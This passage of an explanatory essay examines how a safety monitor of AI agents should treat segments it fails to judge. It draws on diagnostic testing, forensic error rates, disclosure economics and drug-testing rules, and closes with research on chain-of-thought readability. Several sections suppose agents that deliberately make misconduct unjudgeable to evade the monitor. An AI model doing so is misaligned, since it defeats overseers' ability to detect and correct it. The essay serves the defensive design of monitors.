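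A company can check the 4% fairly easily. Nearly all of its agents' real output is innocent, so the share of real segments that go unjudged is almost the same as the share of innocent segments that do. If 12% of real segments went unjudged, the ratio would fall from 3.75 to 1.25, assuming the monitor still failed to judge 15% of misconduct. The company cannot use the log to check the 15% in a similar way.

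### How wide to make the inconclusive range

Some inconclusive results exist because a test's designers chose to allow them. If the test produces a score, they can set one threshold for a positive result and a lower one for a negative result, and give no answer in between. Landsheer compares three ways to do this, using blood levels of an enzyme in 75 women who carried the gene for Duchenne muscular dystrophy and 134 who didn't.

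One method, TG-ROC, sets the lower threshold so that only 5% of carriers fall below it, and the upper threshold so that only 5% of non-carriers lie above it. That left 53% of the women with an inconclusive result, including 31% of carriers and 65% of non-carriers. Carriers were therefore about half as likely as non-carriers to get an inconclusive result (a likelihood ratio of about 0.5), which made it evidence against being a carrier.

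The method also missed its 95% target, since only 86% of the non-carriers who got an answer got the right one. Non-carriers above the upper threshold made up 5% of all non-carriers, but only 35% of non-carriers got an answer, so one in seven of those answers was wrong. Anyone who tunes a monitor's thresholds on all transcripts and then reports its accuracy only on judged ones will have the same problem.

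Another method, the uncertain interval, treats a result as inconclusive only if it is near the enzyme level at which carriers and non-carriers are equally common. It classed 20% of carriers and 21% of non-carriers as inconclusive, so the likelihood ratio for an inconclusive result was close to 1. An inconclusive result was therefore almost no evidence about whether a woman was a carrier, although it was mild evidence under the previous method, which used the same enzyme and the same women.

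### A reporting rule that most studies ignore

Researchers who follow the Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy (STARD) report how they handled indeterminate and missing results. The guidance has a separate item for indeterminate results, explained in EQUATOR Network's *15. Indeterminate results*.

Shinkins and colleagues gathered 22 reviews that had checked whether studies followed STARD. Only 400 of the 1,156 studies (35%) adequately reported their inconclusive results or said that there were none. The share ranged from 0% to 66% between reviews, perhaps partly because the reviewers interpreted the rule differently. *Transparency and completeness of reporting of depression screening tool accuracy studies* later found that 76% of studies did not adequately report how they had handled missing data.

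*Diagnostic Accuracy of Coronary CT Angiography* shows how much reported accuracy can depend on whether inconclusive results are counted. The study covered 95 candidates for a heart-valve replacement, and 28 of the scans were unreadable because of stents, calcium deposits, movement or poor contrast. The paper discloses this and states that its headline accuracy of 85% excludes those 28 patients. The tests gave correct results for 57 of the other 67 patients, which is 60% of all 95.

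Seven of the 28 patients with unreadable scans (25%) had a seriously narrowed artery. The published percentages imply that about 20 of the other 67 (30%) did too. An unreadable scan was therefore neither a sign of disease nor grounds for reassurance. This comparison is possible only because the study reported outcomes for the 28 patients.

### Whether "inconclusive" is an error

Forensic examiners compare a mark from a crime scene, such as a fingerprint or a fired bullet, with a sample from a known source. They usually answer "identification" (same source), "exclusion" (different sources) or "inconclusive". To measure examiners' accuracy, researchers have them judge pairs whose true origin the researchers know. These are called black-box studies because the researchers record the examiners' answers but not their reasoning. American courts consider a method's error rate when deciding whether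 to admit it as evidence, so how a study counts "inconclusive" has legal consequences.

*Accuracy, Repeatability, and Reproducibility of Firearm Comparisons Part 1* (Chumbley, Morris and colleagues, 2021) reports one of the best-known studies, by the FBI and the Ames Laboratory. The study found false identification rates of 0.656% for bullets and 0.933% for cartridge cases. Like nearly all such studies, it included inconclusive answers in the denominator but counted none as errors, which in effect treats them as correct.

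The case for this practice is that crime scene evidence is often partial or damaged. An examiner who says there is too little detail to decide has answered properly, and penalizing that answer would encourage guessing. Biedermann, Bozza and colleagues defend it with decision theory in *Are Inconclusive Decisions in Forensic Science as Deficient as They Are Said to Be?* (2019). Suppose a false identification carries a loss of 100 units, a false exclusion 10 and an inconclusive answer 1. An examiner who is 95% sure of a match would expect to lose 5 units by declaring an identification and 9.5 by declaring an exclusion, so "inconclusive" is the best choice. The losses in this example are invented, but the reasoning holds whenever mistakes are serious enough.

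Khan and Carriquiry (2022), in *Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies*, report that a company that tests forensic examiners counted inconclusive answers as errors until about 1998. Court testimony suggests that the company stopped doing so partly because error rates in firearms work were high.

Critics reply that "inconclusive" lets examiners avoid difficult decisions. Dror and Scurich argued in 2020 that "inconclusive" is wrong if the evidence contains enough information for a decision, and that a panel of experts or the majority of participants could determine when it does. *The Neglected Error* (2024) cites Scurich's later argument that inconclusive answers are not "a pass", and adds that examiners can lower their rate of false exclusions by answering "inconclusive" instead. *How to make better forensic decisions* uses signal detection theory to argue that examiners who may decline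 every hard pair will be accurate on the rest, so a study that allows this provides little information about their performance on hard pairs.

The weakness of Dror and Scurich's proposal is that it measures agreement among examiners rather than accuracy, and a majority of examiners can be wrong. If nine out of ten answer "inconclusive" and one correctly answers "exclusion", their rule could count the correct answer as the error.

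A third position is that an examiner who answers "inconclusive" makes no claim about the source, so the answer can't be right or wrong. Researchers must still decide whether to include these answers in the denominator of an error rate, and they disagreed about this in a handwriting study. Examiners had made 3,713 decisions about samples by different writers and wrongly attributed them to the same writer 114 times, or 3.1%. Kukucka (2022) objected in *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates* that this counts inconclusive answers as correct, and that without them the rate is 114 in 3,166, or 3.6%. Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues (2022) replied in *Reply to Kukucka* that they don't count inconclusive answers as correct when calculating the true negative rate, and that they had also reported the alternative figure.

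Both rates are valid. An innocent person's sample has a 3.1% chance of leading to a false match when an examiner receives it, and a 3.6% chance if the examiner reaches a decision. A monitor's false-alarm rates of 2% and 2.1% in the seeded test differ for the same reason.

Swofford, Lund and colleagues (2024), in *Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science*, think the dispute comes from describing three answers with two error rates. An examiner who always answered "inconclusive" would make no errors but would be useless. Swofford and colleagues recommend publishing the results for all six combinations of answer and ground truth, as Guyll and colleagues (2023), in *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons*, and several others had proposed.

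Two methods with the same error rates can differ in what an inconclusive result implies about the source. For example, two hypothetical methods both make false identifications in 1% of different-source pairs and false exclusions in 1% of same-source pairs. The first is inconclusive on 10% of same-source pairs and 40% of different-source pairs, while the second is inconclusive on 40% of same-source pairs and 10% of different-source pairs. The likelihood ratio of "inconclusive" is therefore 0.25 for the first method and 4 for the second.

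In firearms studies, an inconclusive result seems to favour the suspect. Hofmann, Carriquiry and Vanderplas (2021), in *Treatment of inconclusives in the AFTE range of conclusions*, found that inconclusive results were much more common for different-source pairs than for same-source pairs. A jury that treats "inconclusive" as neutral would then be ignoring evidence of innocence.

Swofford and colleagues call an inconclusive answer appropriate if the examiner followed the method's written criteria and inappropriate otherwise, regardless of the evidence's true source. This distinction is useful for monitors. If a rubric tells the monitor to flag any deleted test and the transcript plainly shows one, "cannot tell" is an inappropriate answer, even if the user had asked for the deletion.

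Another approach is to examine whether inconclusive answers come from the evidence or from the examiners, instead of applying a single rule to all of them. Luby and Kadane (2025) do this for one fingerprint study and one bullet study in *A Variance Decomposition Approach to Inconclusives in Forensic Black Box Studies*. If all examiners give inconclusive answers on the same few pairs, those pairs probably lack detail, but if examiners split on most pairs, the answer depends heavily on the examiner.

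A study of palm prints by Eldridge and colleagues fits the latter description. *Hierarchical Bayesian non-response models for error rates in forensic black-box studies* (Khan and Carriquiry, 2023) reports that at least one examiner answered "inconclusive" on 117 of the study's 126 different-source pairs, but a majority did so on fewer than 30% of those 117. Across the whole study, when one examiner answered "inconclusive", another could reach a decision on the same pair 61% of the time. That decision could still be wrong, so the 61% doesn't show that the inconclusive answers were mistakes. A company could send some of its unjudged segments to a different monitor to learn how often that monitor can judge them.

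### The comparisons that examiners never returned

Black-box studies also lose many answers before scoring begins. Khan and Carriquiry (2022) distinguish unit nonresponse, where an examiner enrolls but returns nothing, from item nonresponse, where an examiner returns some answers but leaves other comparisons blank.

| Study | Examiners who returned nothing | Comparisons left blank by the rest |
|---|---|---|
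| Fingerprints, 2011 | 33.5% | 0.2% |
| Cartridge cases, 2014 | 23.2% | 0.06% |
| FBI/Ames, bullets | at least 32.4% | 35.6% |
| FBI/Ames, cartridge cases | at least 32.4% | 35.1% |
| Palm prints, 2021 | 31.1% | 27.5% |
| Footwear, 2020 | 33.0% | 9.6% |

These figures count any response as an answer, even a statement that the print was too poor to compare. The gaps are wider if only comparison decisions count. In the palm-print study, only 185 of the 328 enrolled examiners (56%) reached a decision on at least one different-source pair. Those 185 left 37% of such pairs undecided, even counting "inconclusive" as a decision.

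Researchers who run these studies usually explain the blanks by saying that examiners are busy. Khan and Carriquiry point out that busy examiners may do the easy comparisons first, so the ones they skip would have produced more than their share of errors. They tested this indirectly by checking whether four characteristics that the palm-print study had linked to higher error rates were also linked to leaving blanks. Examiners employed outside the United States were 19% of the 197 in the analysis but 29% of those who left more than half their comparisons blank (p = 0.049). Examiners from unaccredited laboratories also left more blanks (p = 0.031). The other two characteristics showed no relationship. This is weak evidence because it concerns which examiners left blanks, not which comparisons they would have got wrong.

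Khan and Carriquiry simulated a study to show how many errors missing answers could hide. They modelled it on FBI/Ames, with 173 examiners, 20 different-source bullet comparisons each and 17.9% of answers missing. In one version, examiners left a comparison blank 87% of the time when they would otherwise have made a false identification. The true error rate was 3.6%, but the observed rate was 0.7%, as in the real study, with the errors spread across a similar number of examiners.

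The simulation's 3.6% is not meant as an estimate for the real study. Data released later show that the real study's missing answers followed a different pattern, with all of the false identifications coming from examiners who had left nothing blank. Still, the simulation shows that the same published summary can be consistent with error rates that differ by a factor of five.

The 2023 paper goes further and fits models to the palm-print data. There were 12 false identifications among 2,560 decisions, or 0.5%, but the 226 active examiners had received 4,972 different-source pairs. Let p be an examiner's chance of making an error, a the chance of returning an answer that would be correct, and b the chance of returning one that would be wrong. The probability of a blank is then

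P(blank) = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)(1 − a)

If a and b are equal, the blanks carry no information about errors and the model is "ignorable". In the "non-ignorable" model, a and b can differ. Many blanks can then mean either that examiners skip comparisons for reasons unrelated to errors or that they make many errors and rarely return those answers. The table gives the estimated share of all assigned comparisons that would be false identifications, except in the top row, which covers only the answers returned.

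| Model | "Inconclusive" counted as correct | "Inconclusive" counted as missing |
|---|---|---|
| Blanks left out | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| Ignorable | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Non-ignorable | 8.4% | 28.4% |

The estimates of 8.4% and 28.4% have narrow 95% intervals (7.2% to 9.7% and 26.3% to 30.5%), but these leave out most of the uncertainty. At an error rate of 8.4%, examiners would have made about 418 errors in 4,972 comparisons. The study observed 12, so examiners would have had to withhold about 97% of their errors. At 28.4%, they would have had to withhold more than 99%.

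Khan and Carriquiry could not fit the non-ignorable model in the usual way without strong assumptions, so they fixed several of its settings at values estimated from the same incomplete data. They believe more information about the examiners and the comparisons would lower the estimates, but they can't demonstrate this. With inconclusive answers counted as correct, the worst-case bounds for the same data run from 0.2% to 48.8%. The results are best read as a sensitivity analysis of how far the answer moves within that range when one untestable assumption changes.

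Khan and Carriquiry suggest giving courts the results of both models. They also ask researchers to release every comparison they assigned, including those that got no response, because the palm-print team had declined to release the unanswered ones. Without a full list, nobody could check whether examiners had skipped the pairs their colleagues found difficult. Testers of an AI monitor can easily keep such a list, since they chose every seeded transcript and know which ones got no verdict.

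## When the party being tested can spoil the test

A truck driver who has taken cocaine can spoil a drug test on purpose by drinking a lot of water beforehand or pouring bleach into the cup. Whether the driver does this depends on how the employer treats spoiled tests, so the rule for handling missing results affects how many results go missing and whose they are. By contrast, a fetus can't make a blood test fail on purpose, and misconduct in a segment doesn't cause a server to time out.

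### When silence means the worst

Economists have studied this problem through sellers, who know more about their goods than buyers do. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of boxes that can each hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are in each box and can't lie about it, but may say nothing or something vague, such as "at least three". If the seller says nothing, a buyer should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said "at least three" and charged more. Likewise, "at least six" must mean exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. The seller gains nothing by being vague, so might as well state the true number.

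Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* illustrates the argument with students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. Suppose that only students with at least 3.8 reveal their averages. An employer will assume that a silent student is typical of the rest, who average 2.9, so everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 would do better to reveal theirs. Once they do, the silent students average 2.45, and those between 2.45 and 2.9 have a reason to reveal theirs too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only students at the very bottom have nothing to gain from revealing their averages.

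In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) proves a similar result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and may conceal any of them. The buyer adopts "extreme skepticism", assuming that whatever the salesman withholds is unfavourable, so the salesman does best to disclose everything that matters. If the buyer has time for only a few pieces of data, the salesman shows the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst piece shown. An overseer who lets an agent choose which parts of its work to submit to a monitor should likewise assume that the other parts are no better than the worst part submitted.

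Unravelling happens only if disclosure is truthful and costs the seller nothing, and the buyer knows that the seller has something to disclose. Milgrom notes that his result assumes the buyer can detect concealment, and he does not explore the case where the buyer can't. For a monitor, the equivalent condition is that innocent work always gets a verdict. If it did, an overseer could safely treat every unjudged segment as misconduct.

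### How sceptical people are in practice

Even when the conditions hold, people don't draw the full conclusion. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) tested unravelling in a laboratory game with 324 participants, mostly undergraduates. In each of 45 rounds, a computer drew a whole number from 1 to 5 and showed it to one player, the sender, who could report it truthfully or stay silent. A second player, the receiver, then guessed the number. Receivers earned more when the guess was accurate, and senders earned more when it was high. With perfect unravelling, senders would report every number above 1, and receivers would guess 1 after a silence.

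The paper's 2018 revision reports that senders revealed more than 90% of the 4s and 5s and more than 80% of the 3s, but only 44.5% of the 2s and 11.0% of the 1s. When a sender stayed silent, receivers who got no feedback guessed between 2.2 and 2.3 on average, so a sender with a 2 did better by hiding it.

So many senders hid a 2 that always guessing 1 would have been too low, but the receivers still guessed too high. In a version with ten numbers, the hidden numbers averaged 2.6 and the receivers' guesses averaged 3.4. Receivers seem to have misjudged how often senders with middling numbers stay silent. In one group they estimated that 28% of senders with a 2 had reported it, when 43% had, so they overestimated how likely silence was to mean a 2.

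Telling both players the true number after every round improved receivers' guesses. Receivers in that group guessed 1.9 on average after a silence, and by the last 15 rounds they had almost stopped guessing too high. Paying receivers ten times as much did not noticeably improve their guesses, and neither did showing participants how often senders had reported each number. The published version, *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), concludes that many receivers are not sceptical enough unless they get repeated feedback.

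An overseer who never opens an unjudged segment is in the same position as the receivers without feedback. Undergraduates playing for about $27 each may err more or less than a professional would, and Jin and colleagues caution against assuming the effect would be the same size in other settings. Still, the direction of the error is a reason for a company to find out what some of its unjudged segments contained.

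### Guilty parties who hide among the innocent

Full scepticism would be a mistake if some people are silent because they have nothing to disclose. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) tries to explain why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, even when publishing it would not affect the firm's future earnings. In the version of Dye's model that Smith teaches, some managers have no information and can't prove that they have none. Investors can't distinguish them from managers who are hiding bad news, so they value a silent firm somewhere between an average firm and a bad one. Managers with very bad news stay silent because disclosing it would lead to a lower valuation.

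Let p be the share of managers with nothing to disclose, μ the average value of all firms, and F(T) the share of informed managers whose firms are worth less than T. Informed managers disclose if their firm is worth more than a threshold T and otherwise stay silent. At the threshold, a manager does equally well either way, so T must equal the value that investors assign to a silent firm:

T = [pμ + (1 − p) × F(T) × (average value below T)] / [p + (1 − p) × F(T)]

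The top line adds up the value of the two groups of silent firms, and the bottom line is their share of all firms. Smith proves that there is exactly one such threshold, that it is below the average, and that it rises with p. Firms with something to hide are therefore more likely to stay silent when innocent silence is more common.

Suppose that some of Smith's students have no grade average to show, for reasons unrelated to ability, and that the others' averages are again spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. Solving the equation gives these results.

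| Students with no average to show | Threshold for staying silent | Share of the others who hide | Share of silent students who are hiding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.67 | 33% | 50% |
| 4% | 2.33 | 17% | 80% |
| 1% | 2.18 | 9% | 90% |
| None | 2.00 | None | – |

If 4% of students are silent for innocent reasons, another 16% can gain by staying silent to hide something. Cutting the innocent 4% to 1% only reduces the share who hide to 9%. But silence becomes stronger evidence, because nine in ten silent students now have something to hide, up from eight in ten.

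Silence can also persist because disclosure is costly. Smith illustrates this with a 1983 model by Verrecchia, in which a firm discloses only if the gain in its price exceeds the cost. Similarly, a student who had to pay for a certified copy of his grades would buy one only if correcting the employer's assumption about them would gain him more than the fee.

### The odds when all misconduct goes unjudged

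Dye's point applies to a monitor through the likelihood ratio. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 segments contain misconduct and that whoever is responsible makes all of them unjudgeable. (Whether AI agents could do this is a separate question.) Suppose the monitor also fails to judge 4% of the segments without misconduct. The likelihood ratio is then 100% divided by 4%, or 25, which is the maximum for that failure rate. The unjudged segments include 100 with misconduct and 396 without, so the chance that any one of them contains misconduct is about 20%.

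If the company cuts the rate of innocent failures to 0.4%, only about 40 innocent segments go unjudged. The ratio then rises to 250, and the chance that an unjudged segment contains misconduct rises to about 72%.

| Innocent segments that go unjudged | Likelihood ratio | Unjudged segments, innocent and guilty | Chance that an unjudged segment contains misconduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 25 | 396 and 100 | 20% |
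| 1% | 100 | 99 and 100 | 50% |
| 0.4% | 250 | 40 and 100 | 72% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 10 and 100 | 91% |

The misconduct is the same in every row. The remaining gaps become much more informative because the company has fixed its own time-outs, formatting errors and length limits. Reviewers with time for 50 unjudged segments would expect to find about 10 cases at the 4% rate and 36 at the 0.4% rate. With the lower prior of 1 in 400 from the invented week, the chance that an unjudged segment is a case would be 6% at the first rate and 39% at the second, which is still a large improvement.

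Reducing the gaps helps only if the monitor becomes able to judge the segments it couldn't judge before. If splitting long segments lets it read guilty segments as well as innocent ones, the agent can no longer hide misconduct this way. A company could also reduce its gaps by forcing the monitor to answer yes or no on everything, but the monitor would then guess on the 100 guilty segments and probably clear many of them. The log would no longer mark those segments as unjudged.

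Existing verdicts don't help with this kind of hiding, because none of the 9,504 judged segments contains misconduct. Seeded transcripts help only if the testers hide the misconduct they plant as well as the agent hides its own. The ratio of 3.75 from the invented seeded test would give a chance of misconduct in an unjudged segment of under 4%, instead of 20%.

### Rules that give no reward for withholding

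An overseer has to decide what to believe about a gap and how to respond to it, and the response can create more gaps. In *Classification with Strategically Withheld Data*, Krishnaswamy, Li and colleagues (2021) study this problem for classifiers, programs that accept or reject applicants. The applicants can hide facts about themselves but can't alter them. An applicant will hide a fact only if doing so helps under the classifier's rule, so which facts are missing depends on that rule.

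The main example is American college admissions. Many applicants take both standard tests, the SAT and the ACT, and then decide whether to report one score or both. The college can't distinguish someone who hid a bad ACT score from someone who never took the ACT. This difficulty arises only because some applicants took only one test. If everyone had taken both, the college could reject any application with a missing score, and nobody would hide one.

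In a simplified version, each score is either high or low. If the college could see applicants' full records, it would accept people with two high scores, people with a high SAT and a low ACT, and people who took only one test and did well on it. It would reject people with a low SAT and a high ACT. But those applicants can hide their SAT score and look exactly like people who took only the ACT and did well, so the college has to accept both groups or reject both. With the probabilities in the example, rejecting both produces fewer errors, so honest applicants who took only the ACT are rejected because others could be hiding a low SAT score.

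Krishnaswamy and colleagues call a classifier truthful if hiding information never improves an applicant's result. Let f(x) be 1 if the classifier accepts an applicant with record x and 0 if it rejects them. The classifier is truthful if

f(x) ≥ f(x′) whenever x′ is the record x with some of its entries removed.

When people withhold information strategically, limiting the choice to truthful classifiers doesn't worsen the results. Under any other classifier, each applicant can get some best result by hiding things. A new classifier can give each applicant that result directly, so the results stay the same and nobody has a reason to hide anything.

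They propose three ways to build a truthful classifier.

- MINCUT treats every possible record as a point in a network. Each point has a cost for accepting it wrongly and a cost for rejecting it wrongly, and there is an infinite cost for rejecting a full record while accepting a version of it with entries removed. A standard algorithm finds the cheapest way to divide the points. The result is the best possible classifier if the true distribution of records is known, but with limited data and many features it can fit accidents of the sample.
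- HILL-CLIMBING combines several simpler classifiers. Each uses a fixed set of features and rejects anyone who lacks one of them, and an applicant needs to satisfy only one of the classifiers. The training procedure repeatedly adjusts each classifier on the people whom all the others reject, until the total error stops falling.
- Incentive-compatible logistic regression (IC-LR) gives each applicant a score by adding up their features, each multiplied by a weight. Features and weights can't be negative, and a missing feature counts as zero, so removing one can never raise the score. A feature that counts against applicants has to be recoded first, for example by splitting its values into categories.

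The researchers tested these methods on credit-approval data from four countries, balanced so that guessing would be right half the time. They deleted 20% of the values at random to imitate accidental gaps, then compared the results when applicants reported everything they had with the results when applicants hid values whenever doing so helped them. The baseline in the table below fills each gap with the average or most common value and applies ordinary logistic regression. The figures are percentages of correct decisions. The methods used all available features, split into categories, except that HILL-CLIMBING selected four.

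| Method | Australia | Germany | Poland | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, nobody hides anything | 80.9 | 65.9 | 78.3 | 69.7 |
| Baseline, applicants hide what helps them | 72.3 | 55.4 | 50.3 | 50.1 |
| IC-LR | 80.5 | 65.3 | 77.3 | 66.7 |
| HILL-CLIMBING | 79.4 | 63.2 | 69.4 | 64.9 |
| MINCUT | 53.4 | 50.3 | 49.9 | 55.0 |

The truthful methods have one row each because applicants gain nothing by hiding information under them. IC-LR is between 0.4 and 3 percentage points less accurate than the baseline is when applicants are honest. When applicants hide information, the baseline is no better than guessing on the Polish and Taiwanese data. MINCUT did badly because there were too many features, but with only four it was nearly as accurate as the other two.

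Filling gaps with averages fails because anyone with a below-average value gains by deleting it. A company can't rely on the filled-in value counting against the applicant, but when it does, the method does little harm. On the Australian data with four features, for example, strategic hiding lowered the baseline's accuracy only from 79.6% to 79.1%.

These experiments assume that applicants know the classifier and respond to it perfectly, and that the training data came from people who were not yet hiding anything. They also exclude applicants who can add or alter information. Krishnaswamy and colleagues acknowledge that their methods may hurt people with innocent gaps in their information, such as immigrants with no credit history. They regard this as partly unavoidable, because if one person could be accepted without reporting anything, so could everyone.

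A monitor's rule is truthful if an agent never gets a better outcome by making a segment unjudgeable than by leaving it readable. Software that stores every failed request as "not flagged" violates this condition, because misconduct that the monitor would have flagged gets through when the monitor fails.

### How American transport rules treat a spoiled sample

Drug testers have had to deal with deliberately spoiled samples for decades. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Procedures for Transportation Workplace Drug and Alcohol Testing Programs* (2000), as amended up to July 2026, covers American transport workers in safety-sensitive jobs. Laboratories test them for marijuana, cocaine, amphetamines, PCP and opioids, and must also check whether a urine sample is consistent with normal human urine.

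The laboratory measures every sample's acidity and its level of creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys remove from the blood. It also looks for chemicals that destroy traces of drugs. If creatinine is below 20 milligrams per decilitre, the laboratory also measures specific gravity, the sample's density compared with pure water. These tests have four possible abnormal results.

| Result | What the laboratory finds | What follows |
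|---|---|---|
| Dilute | Creatinine of at least 2 but below 20, and specific gravity between 1.0010 and 1.0030 | The positive or negative result stands, but a negative with creatinine of 5 or less requires a second sample under observation |
| Invalid | The laboratory can't establish that the sample is positive, negative, adulterated or substituted | A medical review, then a second sample under observation if nothing explains the result |
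| Adulterated | A substance that doesn't belong in urine, or an abnormal amount of one that does | A refusal to test, unless the employee proves a medical explanation |
| Substituted | Creatinine below 2, and specific gravity of at most 1.0010 or at least 1.0200 | A refusal to test, unless the employee proves a medical explanation |

A laboratory can call a sample substituted only if two separate portions both meet the criteria. If it never tests a sample, usually because of an uncorrected problem with the paperwork or packaging, it reports the sample as "rejected for testing". This keeps untested samples separate from those that the laboratory tested and couldn't read.

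The rules treat the four results very differently, perhaps because their likelihood ratios differ. Many innocent people produce dilute urine by drinking a lot of water, so dilution alone is weak evidence of tampering. Bleach is strong evidence because hardly any innocent person produces urine containing it. An invalid result lies in between because it can come from tampering, medication or a sample that got too warm. The regulation doesn't give the frequencies needed to calculate these ratios.

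### The medical review

The laboratory sends its findings to a medical review officer, not to the employer. The officer is a licensed physician who isn't allowed to have financial ties to the laboratory. The officer can't tell the employer about a positive, adulterated or substituted result until the review is finished, unless the employer has a special waiver. The officer has to speak to the employee in person or by telephone and ask for a medical explanation.

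If the result is positive, adulterated or substituted, the burden of proof is on the employee. Someone with an adulterated sample has to show that the substance entered the urine through the body. Someone with a substituted sample has to show that they produced, or could have produced, urine that meets the laboratory's criteria for substitution. An employee who cites diet, sex, weight or even a diagnosed illness also needs evidence that it produces such urine.

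The officer must reject some explanations. According to the Code of Federal Regulations, soap, bleach and the disinfectant glutaraldehyde can't get into urine through the body, and nobody can produce urine with creatinine too low to detect. If another explanation seems plausible, the officer sends the employee to a suitable specialist for an evaluation. If the officer then accepts the explanation, the officer cancels the test, and it counts as neither positive nor negative.

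The burden is reversed for some opiate results. If the urine contains less than 15,000 nanograms of morphine or codeine per millilitre, the officer must report the test as negative unless there is clinical evidence of unauthorised use, such as recent needle marks. The exception is when the laboratory finds 6-acetylmorphine, which always makes the test positive. At or above that level, the employee has to explain the result, and the officer can't accept poppy seeds as the explanation. The regulation gives no reason for the difference, but it makes sense if food causes many of the low readings and few of the high ones.

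### A second sample under observation

The procedure for invalid results in the Department of Transportation's *DOT Rule 49 CFR Part 40 Section 40.159* is the closest match to an unjudged segment. The officer and the laboratory first discuss whether a different laboratory might get a result. If not, the officer contacts the employee and asks about medications.

If the employee has an acceptable explanation, the officer cancels the test, and in most cases the matter ends there. If the employee has no explanation but denies tampering, the officer also cancels the test, but the employee must immediately give another sample under direct observation. The employer must give as little advance notice as possible. Notice would give the employee time to prepare another way to spoil the sample, and delay would let drugs leave the body.

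The officer can also find an innocent cause without relying on the employee's word. Urine can become more alkaline if it sits in the heat, so if the only problem is a pH between 9.0 and 9.5, the officer considers how long the sample took to reach the laboratory and how warm it probably got, and may ask the collection site and the laboratory about both. If time and temperature explain the reading, the officer cancels the test and the employee doesn't have to return. Similarly, when a monitor times out, a company can check whether its servers were failing on other requests at the same moment.

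If the observed sample is also invalid, what happens next depends on the reason.

- If the reason is the same as before, the officer cancels the test and normally takes no further action.
- If the reason is different, the employee must give a third sample under observation, with no prior notice at all. The officer should not contact the employee to discuss the result.
- If the records don't show that someone observed the second collection, it doesn't count, and the employee has to repeat it.

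A second invalid result for the same reason clears an employee because observation makes tampering difficult but leaves the employee's body and medication unchanged. Suppose 100 people have unexplained invalid results, of whom 20 tampered with the sample and 80 have an unrecognised medical cause. Under observation, perhaps 1 of the 20 and 40 of the 80 produce the same anomaly again. The likelihood ratio for tampering over a medical cause is then 5% over 50%, or 0.1, and 40 of the 41 people with a repeat result are innocent. The numbers are invented, but a repeat is still evidence of a medical cause as long as observation stops most tampering. A different problem the second time fits a lasting medical cause less well.

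A second failure by the monitor can be evidence of the agent's innocence only if the overseer has changed the conditions so that the agent can no longer cause the failure. Running the same monitor again on the same transcript doesn't change those conditions.

### What counts as refusing the test

The officer reports a verified adulterated or substituted sample as a refusal to test, which is itself a violation, so employees can't avoid the consequences of a positive result by spoiling the sample. An employee with an invalid result who admits to tampering has also refused. If the employee instead admits to using a drug, the officer cancels the test but reports the admission to the employer.

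Avoiding the medical review doesn't help the employee either. When the laboratory has reported an adulterated or substituted sample, the officer can record a refusal without an interview if the employee declines to talk, fails to call within 72 hours of hearing from the employer, or can't be reached for ten days. Failing to attend a further medical evaluation counts as declining to talk. An employee who was seriously ill or otherwise unable to respond has 60 days to ask the officer to reopen the case.

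If an employee with an invalid result ignores the officer's calls, the officer cancels the test and orders a second sample under observation, just as if the employee had answered and had no explanation. The employee gains nothing by staying silent, but the officer never treats the silence as a refusal or an admission. This is close to the truthful rule that Krishnaswamy and colleagues describe, except that the regulation calls for a new measurement, while their rule can only accept or reject.

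### Where the rules burden the innocent

The most common burden on people who have done nothing wrong is having to give a second sample. An employee may have to urinate under observation because they drank a lot of water and had a creatinine reading of 4, or because neither they nor the officer recognised that a medicine had caused their result. If the second sample is also negative and dilute, the officer reports it that way, so the employee doesn't have to keep taking tests.

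For an invalid urine sample, the officer now has to recommend a different kind of specimen, such as saliva, if practical. The rules count any saliva collection as directly observed. Using saliva spares the employee some embarrassment and may also avoid whatever made the urine unreadable.

Someone whose urine naturally meets the criteria for substitution faces a harder problem, because they have to prove it, normally at the interview or within five days. Neither the employer nor the officer has to arrange or pay for the necessary studies, so an innocent employee who can't find a specialist in time could lose the case. As a safeguard, the collector divides each sample between two bottles, and the employee has 72 hours after the officer's notice to request a test of the second bottle at another laboratory. That test can reveal a laboratory error, but it doesn't help someone whose urine is naturally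 unusual.

A cancelled test isn't enough for an employee who needs a negative result, for example to start a job or return to one after a violation. If a long-term medical condition prevents the employee from giving a valid sample, the officer has to look for clinical evidence of illicit drug use instead. The employee can then qualify without a valid urine test, but only after a more intrusive examination than others face.

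## Whether AI agents could make their output unjudgeable on purpose

To make its output unjudgeable on purpose, an AI agent would need the ability to write output that the monitor can't judge while still doing its task, some knowledge of what the monitor fails on, and a reason to avoid a verdict. Most of the evidence from 2025 and 2026 is about the first requirement, and nearly all of that concerns one kind of output, the agent's written reasoning.

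Researchers call this reasoning a chain of thought, or CoT. The model writes it before giving an answer or a command, and it may state a purpose that the actions alone don't show. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with that model, explains that many severe kinds of misconduct are obvious from the actions. But if an agent does badly on a safety test, its actions may not show whether it failed deliberately. If the reasoning is unreadable, a monitor may therefore be able to judge what an agent did but not why.

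### Reasoning that people can't read

Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, measured how readable models' reasoning is when nobody has asked them to hide anything. An AI judge scored each sample from 0 to 4 for legibility (whether a person could follow the reasoning) and from 0 to 4 for completeness (whether it contains every step a person would need to reach the answer). The paper calls completeness "coverage", but it is unrelated to the share of output that gets a verdict. To check the judge, they garbled good reasoning or removed steps from it, and the scores fell as expected.

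They then scored five models on hard problems in science, mathematics and abstract puzzles. Qwen3 235B had the lowest averages, at 97.3% of the maximum for legibility and 95.3% for completeness. The highest averages were 99.9% for legibility, from Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 99.4% for completeness, from Gemini 2.5 Pro. No sample scored below 2 for legibility.

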